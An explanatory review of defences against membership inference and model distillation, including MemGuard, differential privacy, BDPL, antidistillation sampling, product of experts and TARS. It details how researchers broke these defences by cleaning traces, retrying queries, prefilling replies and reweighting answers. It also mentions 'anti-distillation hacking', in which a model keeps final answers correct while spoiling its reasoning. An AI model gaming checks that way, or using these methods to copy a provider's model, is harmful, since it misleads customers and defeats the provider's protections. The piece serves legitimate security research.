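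*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) tried to prevent these attacks, known as membership inference, by altering the probability scores. The provider trains its own classifier to guess membership from scores. For each query, the provider searches for a small change to the scores that leaves this classifier undecided between "member" and "non-member". It applies the change with a probability chosen to keep the average distortion within a set limit. The top label never changes, and repeats of a query always get the same response.

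Without MemGuard, the best attack Jia and colleagues tested was right 81.1% of the time on a data set of places people had visited, compared with 50% for random guessing. With enough distortion, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of every attack they tested to 50%, including two adapted to the defence.

However, the model labelled 100% of its training records correctly and only 60.3% of new ones. An attacker could therefore ignore the scores and guess "member" whenever the label was right. This attack would succeed about 70% of the time, and MemGuard couldn't affect it.

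*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that makes many random changes to a record and counts how often the model's label stays the same. Training records tend to lie further from the boundary between classes, so their labels are more stable, and an attacker can use this stability in place of the hidden confidence score. The table gives the share of correct guesses on four data sets, with equal numbers of members and non-members.

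| Data set | Guess from one label | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Many labels, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (hospital stays) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase (shopping) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location (places visited) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

On the first three datasets, MemGuard defeated attacks that used the model's confidence scores but had no effect on attacks that used only its labels. On Adult, attacks that made extra queries did no better than attacks that used a single label, because the model behaved much the same on new records as on the ones it was trained on.

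These averages overstate what an attacker could prove about one person. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) found that existing label-only attacks did poorly when the attacker could tolerate only a few false accusations. Its own attack does better, but the attacker must first plant data in the training set.

Differentially private training protects against all these attacks because it limits how much any one record can influence the model. Every score and label is computed from that private model, so the post-processing theorem covers them all, and the provider can answer any number of queries without weakening the guarantee. However, private training reduces accuracy. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues tuned it to match the accuracy of an ordinary model, ε rose above 100, which makes the formal guarantee nearly meaningless. They got the best balance by starting from a model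 already trained on other, non-private images, which gave strong protection with only a small loss of accuracy.

### Private text from language models

Retraining a large language model privately takes a lot of computation, so some researchers leave the model unchanged and add randomness as it generates text. This is called private prediction, and its privacy losses add up through composition. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that private fine-tuning incurs privacy loss only during training, whereas private prediction incurs it with every token. By simple addition, a 1,500-token answer with ε = 0.01 per token has a total ε of 15.

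The framework eases this by mixing in predictions from a public model, which use none of the privacy budget, and by using private prediction to generate artificial examples. Under the post-processing theorem, anyone can then reuse those examples indefinitely with no further privacy loss. According to the paper, a performance gap with private fine-tuning will remain.

*DP-Fusion* (2025) protects sensitive words in a document that a model is asked to paraphrase. At ε = 0 the sensitive words have no influence on the paraphrase, and higher values give better text. Its paraphrases had a sixth of the perplexity of those from related private methods. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and lower is usually better. The comparison is only with other private methods, so the paraphrases may still be much worse than an unprotected model's.

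### Why none of this stops distillation

Both of these methods, like private training, protect somebody's data. A distiller usually wants the model's general ability to solve maths problems or write code, and doesn't care whether Anna's record was in the training set. That ability comes from a vast number of records and shows in every good answer.

Differential privacy deliberately allows an analysis to reveal facts that don't depend on any one record. In Dwork and Roth's example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise as a result, but this doesn't count as a privacy breach, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data. A language model that learned algebra from millions of pages would likewise have learned it without any one of them.

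The post-processing theorem applies even to a stolen copy of a model. If the teacher model was trained with differential privacy, training a student on its answers is a further computation on a differentially private output, so the people in the teacher's training data keep the same protection however good the student becomes.

A provider might try to protect many records at once, but for a group of k records the guarantee weakens from ε to kε. If ε is 0.1 for one record, it is 100,000 for a million records, which is no protection. Dwork and Roth regard this weakening as desirable, because a survey should give different results if all its cancer patients are replaced with healthy teenagers.

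The provider could instead treat the whole model as the secret. The definition would then compare answers from the strong model with answers from a weak one, and require them to be hard to tell apart. Suppose the weak model solves 30% of a set of maths problems. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the protected strong model could solve at most 30% × 1.105, or about 33%. To let it solve 90%, the provider would need an ε of at least 1.95 for a single answer, because wrong answers would have to fall from 70% to 10%, a factor of seven. This privacy loss comes from the improvement that customers are paying for, and over 1,000 answers it would total 1,950.

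Encryption avoids this conflict because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. In private data analysis, as Dwork and Roth note, the legitimate recipient and the snoop are the same party, so denying the snoop all information also denies it to the recipient. A distiller with an API account is likewise both legitimate recipient and snoop.

Differential privacy can still keep a model from revealing something that appears in only one record, such as a patient's diagnosis. It might also hide a valuable skill that the model learned from a handful of records, but then honest customers couldn't use that skill either.

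### Blurring a classifier's boundary

*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) adapts a form of differential privacy to defend two-class classifiers, such as one that labels mushrooms "poisonous" or "edible", against model extraction. Attackers learn most about such a model from inputs near the boundary between the classes, so the defence hides the boundary by randomising only the answers to those inputs.

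For each query, the provider shifts the input by a distance Δ in both directions along each feature. If any of the shifted inputs gets the opposite label, the query counts as close to the boundary. Their census data has 109 features, so this check takes up to 218 extra predictions per query. Close to the boundary, the provider returns the true label with probability

1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

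and the wrong one otherwise. It saves the answer in case the same query comes back. The formula ensures that someone who sees two of these answers can't say with much confidence whether the two true labels are the same.

In the main experiments ε was 0.01, so the model returned the true label for borderline queries only 53.5% of the time, little better than a coin flip. After the first 5,000 or so queries, the defence reduced the copy's agreement with the original near the boundary by up to 12%. In three of the four tests, over 80% of answers were unaltered after 20,000 queries. But the altered answers are for borderline cases, such as a mushroom that is hard to classify, where a customer may most need help.

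Zheng and colleagues say that the guarantee holds no matter how many queries an attacker sends. But their inequality covers only two answers at a time, and the saved answers protect only against exact repeats, so an attacker could still average over many slightly different inputs. Later work reports problems of this kind. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) notes that the rate of agreement could approach 90% with many queries. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, considers the defence broken by an attack that floods the API with queries. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) says only that the defence fails against a later attack if the provider doesn't save its answers.

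Even if the guarantee held perfectly, it would hide only the boundary's position within a narrow band. A copy that agreed with the original outside that band would be good enough for most buyers. Widening the band would protect more of the model, but more customers would get random answers.

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) face the same conflict but aim to limit what individually harmless answers can together reveal about a dangerous subject. They prove that any such limit also restricts what honest users can learn. Their proposed mechanism withholds answers at random, and usefulness falls in proportion to the share withheld.

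## Antidistillation sampling and attackers who clean or repeat their queries

A provider that returns only a label can hardly mislead a student model without misleading its customers too. A reasoning model also returns the working that leads to its answer. A customer who asks a math question mostly wants the correct answer, while a distiller wants the working as well, so the provider could try to keep the answer correct but make the working bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) attempts this by changing how the teacher model picks each token as it writes.

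### Scoring each token by the harm it would do

For every candidate token x, the provider needs to know whether training on x would make a student model better or worse at some task, such as school maths. The provider doesn't know the attacker's model, so it uses a proxy student instead, as in ADS-C. It also keeps a set of worked solutions and calculates the proxy's loss, ℓ, on them. The loss rises as the probability the proxy assigns to the solutions falls, so a higher loss means the student is worse at the task.

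The direct method would be to train the proxy on each candidate token separately and measure the loss again each time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that would take 32,000 training steps and 32,000 loss measurements before the teacher could generate one token.

Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. If the training step is very small, the rise in the loss is proportional to the inner product

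⟨∇ℓ, ∇ log q(x)⟩,

where q(x) is the probability that the proxy gives to x. The gradient ∇ℓ, or g for short, is the direction in which a change to the proxy's weights raises the loss fastest. The other gradient is the direction in which training on x moves the weights. If the two directions largely agree, learning x makes the proxy worse at maths.

An inner product has the same value in either order. The number that says how much the loss rises when the proxy learns x also says how much more probable x becomes when the proxy moves along g, that is, when it gets worse at maths. This is much cheaper to measure, because one run of a model gives the probabilities of all tokens at once. The provider computes g once, in advance, and saves two copies of the proxy. One has its weights moved a small distance ε along g, which makes it slightly worse at the task, and the other has them moved the same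 distance the opposite way. Before each new token, the provider runs both copies on the text so far and calculates

Δ(x) = (log q₊(x) − log q₋(x)) / 2ε,

where q₊ comes from the worse copy and q₋ from the better one. This is a finite-difference estimate, which means that it finds a slope from two nearby points. Tokens that the worse copy favours get a positive score.

The teacher then samples from

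p̃(x) = (1/Z) · exp(log p(x) / τ + λ Δ(x)).

Here p(x) is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The setting λ controls the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the formula gives ordinary sampling, and as λ rises the teacher becomes more likely to pick tokens that would harm the proxy.

Suppose the teacher has finished one line of a solution and could start the next with "So", "Then" or "stamped", which makes no sense there. The table uses ε = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and τ = 1, and its probabilities are invented.

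| Token | Teacher | Better copy | Worse copy | Δ | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 70% | 62% | 58% | −3.3 | 0.72 | 50% |
| Then | 25% | 30% | 32% | 3.2 | 1.38 | 35% |
| stamped | 5% | 8% | 10% | 11.2 | 3.05 | 15% |

For "stamped", the difference in log-probability between the copies is log(0.10 / 0.08) = 0.223. Dividing by 0.02 gives a Δ of 11.2, and multiplying by λ gives 1.12. The teacher's probability for this senseless token therefore grows by a factor of e^1.12, or 3.05, from 5% to about 15%. "So" remains the most likely choice.

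Small changes in per-token probability add up over a long trace. If a stray token has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each step, a 300-token trace has a 26% chance of containing at least one. Tripling the chance at each step raises that to 59%.

Savani and colleagues compare antidistillation sampling to a stream cipher, which scrambles each part of a message differently. The penalty changes with every token and depends on a proxy model that the attacker never sees, so an attacker can't learn to reverse it from saved pairs of inputs and outputs, the way D-DAE learned to reverse fixed alterations of probability scores. The attacker also can't discard the alteration and keep a clean label, because the alteration is in the text itself.

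### What the original tests measured

The teacher in the main tests was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model with about 7 billion weights. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, but the attacker's student was Llama-3.2-3B, from a different model family, so the provider had not guessed the student correctly. Savani and colleagues took questions from GSM8K (school maths word problems), MATH (harder mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). The attacker collected traces for 70% of the training questions, and the provider used the other 30% to compute g.

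On GSM8K, a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% lowered the student's from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, the ordinary teacher scored 72% and its student 52%. A 4% reduction in the teacher's accuracy lowered the student's to as little as 40%.

Any method that makes the teacher write worse might hurt the student too, so the paper compares antidistillation sampling with simply raising the temperature. For the same drop in teacher accuracy on MMLU, a higher temperature left the student at about 52%. The difference was largest at high strengths on GSM8K, where antidistillation sampling could push the student below its pre-distillation score while the teacher still got 70% of answers right. Raising the temperature alone did this only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

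Savani and colleagues also shuffled the penalties randomly among the tokens and flipped their signs, which keeps the size of the disturbance but removes the information about which tokens do harm. They take the comparison as evidence that this information matters. During training, the student's loss on the collected traces fell as usual while its loss on held-out problems rose, so it could learn from the traces, but what it learned made it worse at the task.

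Savani and colleagues estimated that the defence roughly doubled the computation needed for ordinary sampling, because each teacher token required running both copies of a proxy about half the teacher's size. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took about 2.9 times the teacher's usual time on GSM8K. A smaller proxy would reduce the computation.

The accuracy figures may also overstate how accurate the defended teacher would be for customers. After each trace, the test program appended the words "Final Answer" and let the model write up to 32 more tokens, so a trace that had strayed from the problem could still end with a correct number. A customer reading the raw output would not have that added answer.

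The attacker in these tests had well-chosen training settings but did nothing else to improve the result. It sent each prompt once and trained on every trace unaltered.

### Deleting the rubbish

Libon and colleagues changed only the attacker's behaviour, keeping the same teacher, proxy, student, training procedure and 5,231 GSM8K prompts. They focused on five strengths, from λ = 0.0553 to λ = 0.107, at which the teacher still answered at least 70% of questions correctly, because they reasoned that few providers would accept a weaker product. At the top of this range, the teacher's accuracy had fallen by about 20 points and the passive attacker's student had lost about 40%. This put the student below the undistilled model, so an attacker who saw the result would have thrown the traces away.

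Reading a few of the traces would have suggested a better approach, because the reasoning is still there, surrounded by junk text. In the problem about Larry, the defended teacher correctly adds 60 minutes of walking and playing to 12 minutes of feeding and gets 72. Then it writes "Palest", repeats the answer, and fills line after line with "xD". In another trace, it works out that Ralph failed to hit 110 tennis balls, then writes about an unusually warm winter in Wisconsin and gives "heating" as a second final answer.

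Libon and colleagues find that the defence tends to insert irrelevant tokens at the start of a trace and between paragraphs. Once the teacher has repeated a senseless token a few times, another repetition becomes the most probable continuation, and the teacher often keeps repeating the token until it reaches the length limit. Allouah and colleagues show a similar trace, in which one sensible sentence about a spaceship is followed by the word "raiding" over and over.

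A program can easily find repetition. The attacker's script goes over each trace three times. It reduces any run of five or more identical characters to one, deletes consecutive identical lines, and collapses repeated phrases of up to six tokens into a single copy. The attacker can run it without making further queries or knowing how the defence works.

This script alone raised the student's accuracy well above the originally reported level, and above that of the undistilled model at all five strengths. It can help this much because the student's loss is a sum over tokens. If a trace has 250 tokens of working followed by 750 tokens of "xD", three quarters of the terms train the student to write "xD", and deleting the repetitions leaves almost only the working.

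Libon and colleagues compared six ways of cleaning the traces, some of them in combination.

| Cleaning method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting repetitions | The script described above | Large gain |
| Deleting repetitions, then other stray tokens | GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, lists the tokens to remove | The student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher |
| Rephrasing | The student model rewrites each trace after seeing two examples | Similar while the teacher stayed above 70%; at greater strengths the student levelled off at about 40% accuracy |
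| Deleting repetitions, then improbable tokens | The student model finds tokens it considers unlikely | Worse than deleting repetitions alone |
| Deleting repetitions, then adding self-talk | A script inserts phrases such as "hmm" and "let me think" | Little further gain |
| Discarding wrong answers | The attacker drops traces that end in the wrong number | Marginal gain |

Deleting improbable tokens probably failed because it removed useful words along with some of the nonsense. The cleaned trace about tennis had lost "First" and "Therefore" but still contained most of the irrelevant text about a Wisconsin winter.

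Antidistillation sampling is useful only if it hurts the student much more than the teacher. After the cleaning shown in the second row of the table, it hurt both about equally. The researchers allowed the outside model only to delete tokens, so that it could not add any knowledge. A real attacker would have no reason to impose this limit and could ask the model to repair the reasoning as well.

### Asking again after a wrong answer

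Cleaning can't correct a wrong solution, but an attacker with an answer key, which GSM8K includes, can check the answer and ask the question again. Libon and colleagues tested attackers who repeated a failed prompt up to one, two or three times and kept one trace per prompt.

With the total limited to 5,231 queries, the same as the number of prompts, retrying failed queries made hardly any difference once the attacker had deleted the repetitions. Each retry uses a query that could have gone to a new prompt. If each attempt had a 70% chance of success and the attacker allowed two retries, a prompt would take 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 queries on average. The budget would then cover only about 3,760 prompts, though a larger share of them would yield correct traces.

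A larger query budget removes that trade-off. Libon and colleagues kept the 5,231 prompts and allowed an average of 1, 1.5, 2, 3 or 4 queries per prompt, with up to two repeats after a wrong answer. An attacker who had tried every prompt and still had queries left went back to the ones that had failed. The student's accuracy rose steadily with the budget. At the three lowest strengths of the defence, two queries per prompt were enough for the student to do almost as well as one trained on traces from ordinary temperature sampling, which had brought the same student to about 65% accuracy in the original evaluation. The damage to the student shrank from as much as 40% to a few percent.

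At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices and call length used earlier, another 5,231 calls would cost only about $326. Rate limits and account bans could raise the real cost, but they are separate defences from antidistillation sampling.

When the provider used ordinary temperature sampling, the student learned about equally well with or without repeated queries. The gain from repeating queries under antidistillation sampling therefore seems to come from undoing the defence rather than from a general advantage of having more correct examples.

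Very strong settings did resist repeated queries. At the largest λ tested, a bigger query budget hardly helped attackers, because asking again rarely produced a correct or clean trace. But honest customers would have been using the same model, and at λ = 0.182 the teacher solved only 67% of the problems within 16 attempts.

### How many repeats is it fair to assume?

The original tests arbitrarily set the query budget to the number of prompts in the data set. An evaluator could make almost any defence look weak by allowing enough queries, so Libon and colleagues wanted a budget based on the defence itself, which they call the matched-utility budget.

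The reasoning starts with honest customers. The provider can't tell them apart from attackers at the moment of sampling, so they get the altered answers too. When an answer is wrong, they have to ask again. If the defence makes a customer ask twice, on average, to get a correct answer, an evaluator should assume that an attacker can ask twice as well. The budget is

Q = D × E[number of queries until the first correct answer],

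where D is the number of prompts and E means the average over them.

If a prompt succeeds with probability a on each attempt, it takes 1/a attempts on average to succeed. Suppose half of the prompts always succeed and the other half succeed 40% of the time. The teacher's accuracy is 70%, but the average number of attempts per prompt is (1 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.75. With 5,231 prompts, the attacker gets about 9,150 queries. Strengthening the defence makes customers retry more often, which gives the attacker more queries.

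At the higher strengths within the 70% limit, where the defence was supposed to protect most, this budget brought the student almost back to its accuracy under ordinary sampling. Libon and colleagues estimated this result from a curve drawn between the budgets they had tested. They also set the budget slightly too low because they left out prompts that the teacher could not solve in 16 attempts. These prompts made up less than 10% of the total in this range.

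The idea is sensible, but it assumes that honest customers recognise a wrong answer. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, but a parent checking a child's homework with the model may believe a wrong number and not repeat the query. An attacker with an answer key can use repeat queries more efficiently than such customers can. The budget is best understood as the minimum a defence should withstand, because a well-funded attacker could easily exceed it.

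### Supplying the first word

If an API accepts prefill, the attacker can choose how each reply begins. Libon and colleagues repeated the previous attack but started every reply with the word "First". The student gained about five more percentage points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, it almost fully recovered at all five strengths of the defence.

One word can have this effect because the defence works best when the teacher is uncertain about the next token. If the teacher in the earlier toy example had given "So" 98%, "Then" 1.5% and "stamped" 0.5%, the same multipliers would have left "So" at 95% and raised "stamped" to only 2%. A solution can begin in many reasonable ways, so the first token is a good place for the defence to insert something odd. Once "First" is in place, the teacher is more certain about what follows, and Libon and colleagues measured lower uncertainty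 across the rest of the trace as well. The defence then changed the most probable token less often.

One math problem shows the difference prefill makes. Alexis starts with $200, spends $143 on clothes, buys a pair of shoes, and has $16 left. Without prefill, the defended teacher wrongly totaled the clothes at $145, subtracted the $16, and concluded that the shoes cost $129. When the attacker asked again and supplied "First", the teacher added correctly and reached $41. The new trace still contained the word "Werner" in several places, but its reasoning was sound.

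A provider can prevent this attack by not offering prefill. DeepSeek's API supports the feature, while Anthropic removed it with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Libon and colleagues did not test other inputs that make the teacher more certain, such as sampling settings or earlier conversation turns, but they expect these to weaken the defence similarly.

### How far the failure reaches

Libon and colleagues tested one defence, on one teacher with 7 billion weights, using school arithmetic problems. They did not look for the strongest attack, so antidistillation sampling may be weaker than their results suggest. But the set-up also favoured the attacker, because the problems have short solutions and a single numerical answer, so a script can check every trace. Someone distilling legal advice or essays could still delete repetitions but would have no answer key for deciding when to ask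 again. They also did not test attackers with fewer queries than prompts, or providers who combine the defence with summaries of the reasoning.

The cleaning script worked because this defence leaves obviously garbled text, which several later defences are designed to avoid. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), co-written by Savani, acknowledges that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical text, nonsensical tokens and loops. It proposes altering traces in ways that are harder to recognise. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) criticises the same unnatural language and the loss of accuracy. It keeps the teacher's original answer but complicates the presentation of the reasoning to distract the student from the core steps. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it, an order that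 people can follow but that may be harder for a student model to learn from.

A script that looks for repeated phrases would find little to remove from fluent text of this kind, so Libon and colleagues' results don't show that these defences fail. But the results do give a reason to distrust the evidence that any of them succeed, because the evaluations of *Hiding in Plain Sight* and the 2025 reformulation method, like those of antidistillation sampling, used an attacker who sent each prompt once and trained on the responses without cleaning them. An obvious way for an attacker to counter reordered reasoning would be to have another model put the steps back in order.

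Making the text fluent is also harder than it sounds. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes a failure it calls "anti-distillation hacking", in which a model keeps its final answers correct but damages the reasoning that precedes them. Such a model would score very well on a test that checks only the final answer, but a customer who wanted to follow the reasoning would get a bad product.

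Attackers can also give more weight to the most useful traces, which Allouah and colleagues found effective against antidistillation sampling, or continue training the student by trial and error, the subject of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### The argument from openness

Supporters of antidistillation can argue that even a breakable defence could benefit ordinary users. Training a strong reasoning model is expensive, and copying one from its reasoning traces costs a fraction as much, so providers hide token probabilities and shorten or withhold the reasoning. In their conference slides, Savani and colleagues list "Distillation discourages user access" among the harms of distillation to third parties. If traces were less useful for copying a model, providers would have less reason to hide them from everybody else.

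Visible reasoning helps customers see how the model reached an answer and judge whether to trust it, which is one of the arguments against hiding traces in the 2025 paper on reformulating them. On this view, a slightly damaged trace should be compared with no trace at all, and a defence that only makes copying slower or more expensive could persuade a provider to show more reasoning.

There is also a safety argument. Savani and colleagues note that distillation often fails to preserve a model's safeguards, so the copy may help with requests that the original would refuse. Allouah and colleagues cite Trockman and Savani (2026) for the related concern that distillation spreads safety-relevant capabilities faster. Someone with that concern could reasonably value a delay of a few months.

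The argument only works, though, if the defence burdens the attacker more than everyone else. The results with the matched-utility budget suggest that antidistillation sampling doesn't. An attacker who repeated each prompt no more often than an honest customer would need to, and then ran a free cleaning script, got nearly all the benefit of undefended traces. The customer paid for the same number of repeats and also had to read the nonsense in the answers. The provider also used two to three times the usual computation on every answer.

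If somebody breaks the defence, a provider that trusted it enough to publish full traces has also given away its best training material and can't take it back, whereas a provider that hid its traces and added a weak defence to its summaries has lost little. Libon and colleagues argue that the provider that published its traces could be worse off than with no defence at all, because the false sense of security may stop it from looking for a better one.

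## Attackers who choose which answers to learn from

An attacker who can't send more queries and doesn't want to edit the collected traces can still train mostly on the best ones. Allouah and colleagues treat this as a game in which the provider first decides how to alter the model's outputs, and the attacker then decides how much to learn from each one.

### The rules of the game

Let p(y) be the probability that the undefended teacher gives the answer y to some prompt, and r(y) the probability once the provider has added its defence. Let s(y) be the share of the student's training that goes to y. The provider can't move r far from p, because customers would get bad answers. The attacker can't move s far from r, because it has only the answers the provider released. The game measures both distances with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

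D(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) log (r(y) / p(y)),

which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as r favours answers that p makes unlikely. Averaged over prompts, D(r ‖ p) can be at most ε and D(s ‖ r) at most ρ. A passive attacker has ρ = 0 and trains on everything equally.

Each answer also has a value v(y), which is high if training on it helps the student a lot. The attacker wants the average value of its training material to be as high as possible, and the provider wants to keep even the best average the attacker can reach as low as possible:

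min over r, max over s, of Σ s(y) v(y).

For a fixed defence r, the attacker's best response is

s*(y) = r(y) · e^(ηv(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the shares add up to 1 and η is as large as the limit ρ allows. This is called an exponential tilt. To see why it is best, take any other way of weighting the answers, s, and expand the definition of D(s ‖ s*). The result is

η Σ s(y) v(y) − D(s ‖ r) = log Z − D(s ‖ s*).

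The left side is the value the attacker gains minus the distance it has to move. On the right, log Z doesn't depend on s, and the divergence is zero only when s equals s*, so s* is the best weighting.

The same argument with the sign reversed gives the provider's best response to a passive student:

r*(y) = p(y) · e^(−λv(y)) / Z,

with λ set by ε and a different Z. The table applies both formulas, with η = λ = 0.5, to four made-up answers to one maths problem. The undefended teacher would give each of them a quarter of the time.

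| Answer | Value | Student's weight, no defence | Probability with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct solution | 2 | 48.6% | 5.7% |
| Correct but rambling solution | 1 | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| The question again, then a guess | 0 | 17.9% | 15.5% |
| One good sentence, then one word repeated to the end | −3 | 4.0% | 69.4% |

For the first answer, e^(0.5 × 2) is 2.72. The other three give 1.65, 1 and 0.22, for a total of 5.59, so the first answer's weight is 2.72 / 5.59, or 48.6%. The average value of the student's training material rises from 0 to 1.15. In the last column, the teacher gives the useless answer more than two thirds of the time. No provider could sell a model that did this, so in practice ε would limit λ to a much smaller value.

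Putting the provider's formula into the attacker's shows how fragile the defence is in theory:

s*(y) ∝ p(y) · e^((η − λ)v(y)).

If η equals λ, the two tilts cancel and the student learns from exactly the mix of answers the undefended teacher would have given. An attacker can't fully achieve this in practice because it has to estimate the values, its estimates will differ from the provider's, and it can't give extra weight to a good answer it never collected.

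### How the attacker estimates an answer's value

The attacker needs some worked solutions of its own, such as part of GSM8K's published training set. For each trace, it calculates the inner product that antidistillation sampling uses to steer the teacher towards harmful tokens, but reverses the sign and uses its real student instead of a proxy. A trace gets a positive value if training the student on it would make the correct solutions more probable.

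The attacker's program applies the exponential formula within each small batch of traces, so it weighs answers to different questions against each other and needs only one answer per question. It recalculates the values as the student changes. In the experiments, η was 0.5 and a batch held six traces. The program gave a high weight to a trace that spells out the arithmetic for Jack's mileage and a low weight to the spaceship trace that repeats "raiding".

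### Mixing the teacher with a weaker model

The provider can also use the theory to design a cheaper defence. Calculating gradients while the teacher writes is slow, so Allouah and colleagues replace the gradient-based value with a simple difference,

v(y) = log p(y) − log q(y),

where q is the probability that a proxy student gives to the answer. The value is high when the teacher finds an answer much more likely than the proxy does, which suggests that the answer contains something the proxy hasn't learned. Putting this value into the provider's best response gives

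r(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(−λ(log p(y) − log q(y))) = p(y)^(1−λ) · q(y)^λ.

The defended teacher is a weighted product of the two models' probabilities, which is why the method is called product of experts. A program can't compare all possible answers, so it applies the formula to one token at a time.

Suppose the teacher gives "So" 70%, "Then" 29.9% and the senseless "stamped" 0.1%, while the proxy gives them 30%, 69.9% and 0.1%. With λ = 0.65, the strength in the main GSM8K comparison, "Then" rises to 56% and "So" falls to 44%, but "stamped" stays at about 0.1%. A token that both models give a very low probability stays improbable. Antidistillation sampling lacks this protection because it raises the probability of tokens that harm the student, even if neither model would normally write them.

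Product of experts takes less compute than antidistillation sampling because it runs one ordinary proxy once per token instead of two altered copies, and it needs no gradients. But at λ = 0.65 the weaker model has more influence on each token than the teacher does, so customers are using something between the model they paid for and a much smaller one.

### What reweighting recovered

Allouah and colleagues used the same teacher, proxy and student models as the original tests of antidistillation sampling, so that only the attacker's method would differ. They trained each student three times and averaged the results. The table shows each defence at a single strength, chosen so that the two defended teachers have similar accuracy.

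| Test | Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Undefended | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.00× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |
| MATH | Undefended | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.00× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.85× |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.33× |

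On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5. The teacher also lost about 5 points, so against an attacker who reweights, the defence hurt customers and the attacker about equally. Product of experts did slightly better, lowering the adaptive student's score by 7 points and the teacher's by about 6. Reweighting made no real difference when the teacher was undefended, so the adaptive student's gain came from undoing the defence, as did the gain Libon and colleagues got by repeating their queries.

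The MATH results support the same conclusion but are less certain. The student learned so little from the undefended traces that a defence could take away only a few points, and the passive result for product of experts has a standard error of almost 3 points.

Reweighting also did much better than a crude filter. When the attacker discarded every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script, or a token repeated more than eight times in a row, the passive student gained only 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling and 5.5 against product of experts. The adaptive student, trained on the full set of traces, beat these filtered students by 15.7 and 12.7 points. Libon and colleagues got large gains from deleting repetitions, but their script kept the useful part of each damaged trace instead of discarding the whole trace, as this filter did.

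Both defences depend on how well the provider tunes them. With a proxy half the size, antidistillation sampling at its old strength reduced the teacher's accuracy to 21%. Retuning brought the teacher back to 82%, and the adaptive student again reached 52%. Product of experts still worked at its old setting, though the teacher's accuracy fell to 78%.

### Why the true leakage could be higher

Allouah and colleagues call the leakage they measured a lower bound. Their attacker sent no extra queries, did not choose its prompts and did not rewrite any traces. An attacker who can do those things can also reweight what they collect, so their best attack must recover at least as much as reweighting alone.

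That is true of the best attack, but a particular attacker may recover less. Reweighting requires trustworthy solutions to the kind of problem the attacker cares about and extra gradient calculations for every trace. Both requirements were easy to meet for school maths and a student with 3 billion weights. An attacker who wants a teacher's skill at drafting contracts may have few good contracts to compare against, and that shortage could be why they are distilling.

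### Accuracy is not enough to judge a trace

To measure how useful the traces were to customers, Allouah and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score them from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify each step, see its relevance and check it. Product of experts yielded more high-scoring traces than antidistillation sampling on both GSM8K and MATH. A person scored 30 of the traces without knowing which teacher wrote them, and their scores differed from Claude's by 0.4 points on average.

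In one problem, the task is to find how many seats stay empty on a plane with 12 rows of eight if passengers may use only three quarters of each row. The undefended teacher reaches 24 after a long stretch of reasoning in which it checks its arithmetic several times. Product of experts gives four short numbered steps. Antidistillation sampling produces "raid raid raid", a mention of the Raiders, and the question again, but no solution.

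A defence can do very well on accuracy and still leave customers almost nothing to read. Ma and colleagues proposed trace rewriting, in which a language model rewrites each finished trace to make it less useful for training. They reported that it raised the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8% to 91.6% and cut a student's from 57.7% to 8.6%. Allouah and colleagues found that in the 5,231 rewritten traces Ma and colleagues published, the median length had fallen from 240 words to two. A provider could get much the same effect by not sending the trace.

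### Hiding the damage

Selecting traces helps an attacker only if some are better than others and the attacker can tell which. *Hiding in Plain Sight* focuses on the second condition. It argues that a defence has to limit how visibly it changes a trace, because an attacker who notices the damage can discard the trace or ask for another. In its formal game, the provider can therefore make only changes that are hard to detect, and the attacker can choose the best of many training methods.

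The defence it proposes, TARS, deletes a few sentences from each finished trace. It targets "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning. Many of them state a plan or a doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", and contain no calculation. The provider finds them using the model's attention, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Some parts of the network, called receiver heads, concentrate their attention on a few much earlier sentences. A sentence scores highly if, in these heads, tokens much later in the trace keep drawing on it.

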